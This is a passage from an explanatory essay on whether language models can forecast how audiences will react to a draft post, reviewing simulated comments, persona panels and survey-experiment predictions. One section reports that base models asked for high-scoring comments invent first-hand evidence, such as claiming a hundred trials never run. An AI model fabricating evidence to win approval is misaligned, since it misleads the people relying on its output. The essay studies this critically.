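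The other tests concern people the model has never encountered. Mary has no past, the target in the persuasion game is a program, and the tailor and surgeon are two copies of one model. Even the real speakers in the counselling sessions appear only in short excerpts or descriptions. These tests measure whether a model can reason about somebody's beliefs in general, but not whether it can learn from two hundred comments that the regular distrusts statistics from advocacy groups or softens when the author admits a mistake.

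An author needs a chatbot that can work out the regular's views from her comments and then use those views to predict her reaction. A chatbot that can't use beliefs reliably may describe her views accurately and still predict the wrong comment. If it uses beliefs well but has misread her comments, it will make a coherent prediction about somebody else. GPT-5's results on the Pringles stories are a reason to worry that chatbots can't use beliefs reliably, but Gemini 3 Pro's results on the conversations suggest that some newer models may have largely overcome this problem.

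Researchers could test the second more directly with the r/changemyview archive, without posting fake comments. Users there award deltas to replies that changed their minds. For each frequent poster, researchers could give a model the person's earlier posts and deltas and ask it which reply to their latest post persuaded them. As a control, they could give the model a stranger's history instead.

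## Forecasting how an audience will receive a draft

The general reaction of readers to a post should be easier to forecast than the reaction of one regular commenter. Models predict the average effect of a message in a survey experiment fairly well, but they have been much worse at predicting which post will do better online.

### Simulated comments before posting

Gwern Branwen writes in *Virtual Comments* that asking a chatbot to criticise an essay usually gets flattery or obvious points. He suggests asking instead for simulated comments from particular users of the discussion forum LessWrong, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky or Gwern himself. Almost every model has been trained on their writing, and imitating them might pull the model out of its assistant's voice. The proposal, which came out of an August 2024 conversation about adding language models to LessWrong, suits well-known writers better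 than lesser-known regular users.

In the full version, LessWrong would fine-tune a model on all its posts and comments, along with each comment's author, date and *karma* (its score from readers' votes). Given a draft, the model would write a comment as each chosen user, then the replies that comment might get. A simpler version would instead put the site's text into a very long prompt. *Prompt caching*, which saves the model's processing of a text for reuse, would keep this affordable, since processing millions of tokens could cost about a dollar each time.

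The prompt would also include the author's own past posts and discussions. The simulated comments would appear under the draft, sorted into types such as typos, confusing passages and related work, and would disappear when the author published it. Gwern would rather waste computation than the author's time, so software would discard any comment with a low predicted score.

### Invented evidence

Gwern also reports that simulated comments can include made-up evidence. Oliver Habryka, who took part in the conversation, showed him comments that a base model had written when asked for high karma or high agreement. Highly rated comments on LessWrong often cite sources or personal experience, so the model invents some. If a post suggests that a technique might help, a simulated Gwern might reply that he has tried it over 100 times and it never worked. The real Gwern almost certainly hasn't tried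 it that often, and nobody has if the technique is new.

Bayes' rule shows why asking for a high score has this effect:

p(comment | high score) ∝ p(high score | comment) × p(comment)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% of comments report extensive first-hand testing. If 60% of those get a high score, compared with 10% of other comments, they make up

0.006 / (0.006 + 0.099) ≈ 6%

of high-scoring comments. Asking for a high score therefore makes such reports about six times as common. On the real site, most people who report 100 trials have presumably done them. The model has learned that these reports are popular, but it has no trials to report.

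Gwern considers having the model write a comment first and predict its score afterwards, so software can keep only the best. This might produce better comments, but it wouldn't remove the invented evidence. If the model's probabilities were consistent, keeping only the comments with high predicted scores would give the same mix as asking for high scores at the start. He also suggests sampling comments at random score levels, or generating some at every combination of karma and agreement and picking from those, but he doesn't claim that any of these ideas solves the problem.

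### Useful comments and likely comments

An invented report could still help the author notice that the post should say whether anyone has tested the technique, but it would be a very poor prediction of what Gwern will say.

Gwern's proposal is mostly meant to give authors useful feedback. If a model can generate an obvious objection that Yudkowsky would make, the author might as well address it, even though Gwern thinks the real Yudkowsky is unlikely to comment. Gwern also wants some feedback that LessWrong users don't normally post, such as a list of typos.

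An accurate prediction can also be useless. Many real comments thank the author, make a joke or argue about a side issue, and predicting these wouldn't improve the draft. Asking for high-karma comments makes the simulated comments less typical. An author who gets ten excellent simulated objections still can't tell whether 5% or 50% of readers will object.

A forecast's usefulness and its accuracy need different tests. To measure usefulness, researchers could give simulated comments to a random half of authors and see whether readers prefer their published posts to those of the other half. To measure accuracy, they would compare the forecast with the real reception.

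### Choosing a message with a simulated audience

In *Improving Interpersonal Communication by Simulating Audiences with Language Models*, Liu, Yen and colleagues (2023) came close to testing whether simulating an audience is useful. They gave GPT-4 a situation and a goal, such as a chief executive who wants to sell as many phones as possible. GPT-4 came up with three ordinary pieces of advice and one unorthodox one. It then wrote three messages for each piece of advice and three for each pair of pieces, 30 in all.

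Next, GPT-4 listed the people whose reactions mattered, such as customers and the media, and gave each a weight. It played each of them in turn and compared the messages two at a time. The system chose the message that won the most weighted comparisons.

The researchers did this for eight situations and had 652 people in the UK rate how well the messages would serve the speaker's goal, from 0 to 10. In the table, agreement is how often GPT-4 preferred the message in a pair that people rated higher on average, and guessing would score 50%.

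| Situation | Average message | Chosen message | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline statement after a crash | 6.03 | 7.95 | 63% |
| Phone launch | 6.03 | 7.05 | 67% |
| Haggling with a vendor | 5.95 | 5.85 | 53% |
| Barista and customer | 4.08 | 5.40 | 64% |
| Sharing secrets | 5.36 | 5.55 | 78% |
| Dating profile | 5.41 | 5.05 | 41% |
| Complimenting a date's jacket | 6.75 | 6.70 | 43% |
| Argument in a marriage | 6.18 | 7.80 | 65% |
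| Mean | 5.72 | 6.42 | 59% |

Using a simulated audience to choose the message raised ratings by 0.7 points on average. The system's benefit seems to come from this selection, because its average message was rated no higher than what GPT-4 wrote when just asked what to say (5.6, or 5.9 if GPT-4 reasoned first). But each chosen message is a single text with about 20 ratings, so the gain in any one situation is uncertain. In three of the eight situations, the simulated audience made the choice slightly worse.

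In the haggling situation, GPT-4 favored messages that offered to promote the vendor's work on social media in return for a discount, but people rated these messages lower than the rest. Removing the offer raised agreement between GPT-4 and people from 53% to 69%, but the researchers knew to remove it only because they had the human ratings, which an author with a draft wouldn't have.

Liu and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on 500 pairs of Reddit comments from five forums. One comment in each pair had at least three times as many upvotes as the other, which should make the winner easier to spot. On average across the forums, GPT-4 picked the winner 71% of the time when it only reasoned about the post and 72% when told to imagine being a user of the forum, so the simulation barely improved its predictions.

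Describing the audience in more detail could help or hurt. Telling the simulated user to prefer funny comments raised accuracy from 60% to 70.5% on a cooking forum, but lowered it from 79% to 62% on a social science forum with strict rules about citing sources. An author who knows the readership well could probably write a better description than GPT-4 would. GPT-4 is now old, and a 2026 model might do better at all of this.

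### Two thousand Hacker News users

*I Cloned 2,000 Hacker News Users to Predict Viral Posts* (Taylor, 2025), published in the technology and business newsletter Every, describes a larger simulation of an audience. Taylor created 1,903 personas based on real commenters on Hacker News, a site where people vote on links. He took 1,147 headlines from a single day and asked the personas to pick the top stories from a mix of successes and flops. They were right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

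A coin flip is a weak baseline because it doesn't show what the personas added. The same model with no personas would be a fairer comparison, and the Reddit results suggest that this might do about as well. Telling top stories from flops is also easier than predicting which of two middling posts will do better.

Even so, 60% accuracy could be useful. If forecasts and real popularity both follow bell curves, picking the better of two random headlines 60% of the time corresponds to a correlation of about 0.31 between forecast and popularity. An author who wrote five headlines and used the one with the best forecast would then gain about 0.36 standard deviations in popularity over picking at random (0.31 × 1.16, where 1.16 is how many standard deviations above average the best of five is expected to be). But five headlines for the same post differ much less than five unrelated stories, so the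 real gain would be smaller.

The title of *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction*, a journal article on reactions to social media posts, would also describe Taylor's result.

### Fifty pairs of LinkedIn posts

Companies now sell simulated audiences to marketers, which makes independent tests valuable. Ermut's *Audience Simulation* (updated April 2026) tested 19 models from 2024 and 2025 on pairs of LinkedIn posts, one pair from each of 50 authors. The models had to predict which post got more likes, comments and shares within a week, given the text, the type of media and the author's approximate follower count. Pairing posts by the same author is good design because a model can't do well just by picking the more popular author.

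Eleven of the 19 models scored between 0.52 and 0.60, where guessing would score 0.50. DeepSeek V3 did best. The average across all 19 was 0.48, and GPT-5 scored 0.46.

With only 50 pairs, these scores don't show that any model beat chance. A model that guessed would score from 0.36 to 0.64 about 97% of the time. If all 19 models guessed independently, at least one would reach 0.60 about 87% of the time. Ermut explains the ranking by how well each model detects features such as a personal lesson or a direct question, but the ranking may be mostly chance. The test would need nearly 800 pairs to reliably distinguish a model that is right 55% of the time from one that is guessing.

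OpenAI's o1 had the lowest score, 0.22, or 11 out of 50. Random guessing would score that low less than once in 10,000 attempts. Reversing every answer would have given o1 0.78, far above any other model's score. Perhaps o1 consistently favors posts that people ignore, but a mistake in recording its answers seems at least as likely.

### Average effects in experiments

Forecasts look much better when models predict how a message changes people's answers on average. *Can large language models help predict results* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test in which GPT-4 forecast the results of a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the real effects, about the same as the pooled forecasts of 119 experts (0.87) and far higher than GPT-3.5's (0.07).

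The largest test, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), covers 70 survey experiments with 119,330 Americans and 469 effects. The researchers gave GPT-4 the profile of an imaginary participant and one version of an experiment's text, and asked how that person would answer. They repeated this for many profiles and each version, averaged the answers for each version, and used the differences between the averages as the predicted effects.

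The predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. An earlier version, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85 over a slightly different set of effects. Correlations stayed high for studies that had not been published or posted before GPT-4's training cutoff, so memorised results can't explain those correlations.

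GPT-4 was much better at ranking effects than at estimating their size. Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, notes that it predicted effects about twice as large as they really were. This doesn't lower the correlation, since predictions of 2, 4 and 8 points correlate perfectly with real effects of 1, 2 and 4. An author told that a new introduction will win over 10% more readers should therefore expect something closer to 5%, and even that assumes blog readers behave like survey participants. According to taz's *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft*, human forecasters exaggerate effects in the same way.

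Accuracy was lower on a second set of 606 effects from 15 *megastudies*, which test many interventions against one another. taz describes these as field experiments. If so, they are closer to an author's situation than a survey is. Pooled expert forecasts were about as inaccurate, so these effects may just be hard to predict.

*The AI interviewer* describes two related projects. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (2025) reports about 78% accuracy across 276 field experiments in economics. That figure is hard to judge without a baseline, since always predicting the result the experimenters hoped for might also score well. Cui and colleagues used GPT-4 to repeat 154 psychology experiments and recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on another.

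### Why averages are easier than individuals

These results are compatible with the poor performance of digital twins, because a forecast of an average can be right even if it contains no information about individuals. Gupta (2026), in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, still reported in September that twins don't replicate the views of the people they are based on.

Suppose a gentler opening to the post leads 45% of readers to rate it one point higher and 15% to rate it one point lower, and makes no difference to the rest. The average rises by 0.3 points. A model that predicts a rise of 0.3 for everybody gets the average exactly right but doesn't identify which readers will like the change. Similarly, the Twin-2K-500 twins reproduced the average effect of describing a choice as a loss but didn't predict which people it influenced.

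Models' training data also contains a vast amount of writing about what people generally find convincing, unfair or rude, and probably very little about what the regular does. And when researchers average over thousands of participants, the participants' moods and misreadings largely cancel out too, so the average is a much steadier target than one person's answer.

### Realistic readers can give the wrong comparison

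An author choosing between two drafts needs to know the difference in how readers would respond to them. A simulation can produce very realistic readers and still get this difference wrong. If it rates one draft 3 points too high on a 100-point scale and the other 3 points too low, both ratings are close to correct, but the difference between them is off by 6 points. Rating both drafts 10 points too high would make each rating less accurate but leave the difference exactly right.

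Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, found this problem in practice. They used three small models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku) to simulate 59,508 people from 62 countries who had taken part in an experiment on climate change. The experiment tested how 11 interventions, such as telling people that scientists agree about climate change, affected participants' beliefs, their support for climate policies and whether they took action.

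The language models predicted individual answers almost as accurately as conventional statistical models fitted to the data. Their predictions were off by 24 to 26 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 23 to 24 for the statistical models. But their estimates of the interventions' effects were off by about 9 points, compared with about 4 for the statistical models.

Making the simulated answers more realistic often made the estimates of an intervention's effect less accurate. Li and Ji tested how well several prompts predicted the answers of people who had received no intervention, as a researcher without experimental results would have to. The prompt that predicted best included examples from similar respondents, but it made the effect estimates less accurate in 8 of the 9 combinations of model and outcome. For Claude 3 Haiku's estimates of people's actions, the error rose from 8 points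 to 44. A prompt based on a psychological theory gave the best effect estimates for all three models, but a researcher choosing prompts by realism wouldn't have consistently picked it.

An author could easily make the same mistake by adjusting a prompt until the simulated comments sound right. That may make the comments more realistic without improving the forecast of which draft will do better. Fine-tuning carries the same risk. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on 2.9 million answers from 210 experiments. This brought predicted answers in new experiments 36% closer to the real distributions. That is a large gain in realism, but realism alone doesn't show that a model compares two messages well.

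Actions were the hardest outcome to predict. The correlation between belief in climate change and taking action was only 0.11 among real participants, compared with 0.39 among those simulated by GPT-4o-mini and 0.75 with the theory-based prompt. The simulated people acted on their beliefs far more consistently than real people do. Similarly, a simulation may predict that readers who agree with a post will share it, when most of them won't.

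### Why more simulated readers may not help

Taylor used nearly 2,000 personas, but simulated readers that run on the same model are likely to share mistakes, so an audience that large is not necessarily more reliable than one of ten. A larger sample helps in an ordinary poll because one person's quirks have little to do with another's.

Call the difference between a simulated reader's rating and the real reader's rating the error. Suppose the errors average zero, each has variance *s*², and any two have correlation *r*. The variance of the average error over *n* readers adds up *n* variances and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances and divides by *n*²:

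[*ns*² + *n*(*n* − 1)*rs*²] / *n*² = *s*²[*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*]

The second term shrinks as the audience grows, but the first stays the same. The table gives the standard deviation of the average error when *s* = 1.

| Simulated readers | Unrelated errors (*r* = 0) | *r* = 0.2 | *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| 2,000 | 0.02 | 0.45 | 0.71 |

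If readers' errors have a correlation of 0.2, going from 10 readers to 2,000 reduces the error only from 0.53 to 0.45. Those 2,000 readers are about as informative as five whose errors are uncorrelated.

Nobody has measured *r* for a blog's simulated readers, but there is reason to doubt that it is near zero. In Roytburg and Ippolito's study, an agent's word choice identified its persona only 33% of the time, far less often than it identified the underlying model. This result concerns style rather than opinions, but it suggests that a model keeps much of its usual behaviour when given a persona.

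Ermut describes a project in which the vendor Artificial Societies tested six versions of a corporate message on over 5,000 personas, producing 189,756 responses. The number of responses is very weak evidence of accuracy, and Ermut does not compare the responses with how real audiences received the message.

Comparing drafts helps with some shared errors. If the model scores everything too high, the excess cancels out when the author subtracts one draft's score from the other's. The error doesn't cancel if the model overrates something that only one draft has, as GPT-4 did with the offer to promote the vendor's work. An author can also run the simulation on old posts, measure its average error against their real reception, and correct new forecasts by that amount.

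People with different blind spots help more than extra personas. Suppose the author has ten simulated readers with *r* = 0.2 and adds two friends whose errors are as large as a simulated reader's but unrelated to anyone else's. Weighting them properly brings the error down to

1 / √(1/0.28 + 2) ≈ 0.42

which is better than 2,000 simulated readers. Friends may share blind spots too, or be too polite, so this is optimistic. But it fits a finding that Bickley reports from the study by Ashokkumar and colleagues, that combining GPT-4's forecasts with human ones was more accurate than using either alone.

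### Votes that attract votes

Even a perfect model of every reader couldn't fully predict how a post will do on a site with visible votes. Taylor points out that people respond to how many votes a headline already has, so one extra early vote can greatly change how well the headline does.

A simple model shows how strong this effect can be. Two equally good posts start with one vote each, and every new voter picks a post with probability equal to its share of the votes so far. After many votes, the first post's share is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. If the first post gets the first new vote, its chance of finishing ahead rises from 50% to 75%. Real voters also care about a post's content, so real outcomes are less random. But a 2006 experiment by Salganik, Dodds and Watts, cited by Liu and colleagues, found that seeing other people's choices made the success of songs in an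 artificial market more unequal and harder to predict.

Ranking algorithms add to the effect because they determine who sees the post. In Roytburg and Ippolito's simulated network, a post's position depended on how recent it was and on the logarithm of its number of comments. Going from 1 comment to 10 raised a post as much as going from 10 to 100, so the first few comments had a large effect. They also added random noise to each agent's feed, partly to keep all the agents from concentrating on the same posts.

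A simulated reader who sees only the draft doesn't see other people's votes or the posts competing for attention, so its rating is a better guide to what people will think of the post than to how many will see it. This limitation matters more for a link on Hacker News than for a blog whose readers mostly subscribe by email. Researchers could estimate how predictable a post's success is by finding links that people submitted to the same site more than once and comparing their scores. That would give a rough ceiling on forecast accuracy, similar to the one surveys get from asking the same people the same questions twice.
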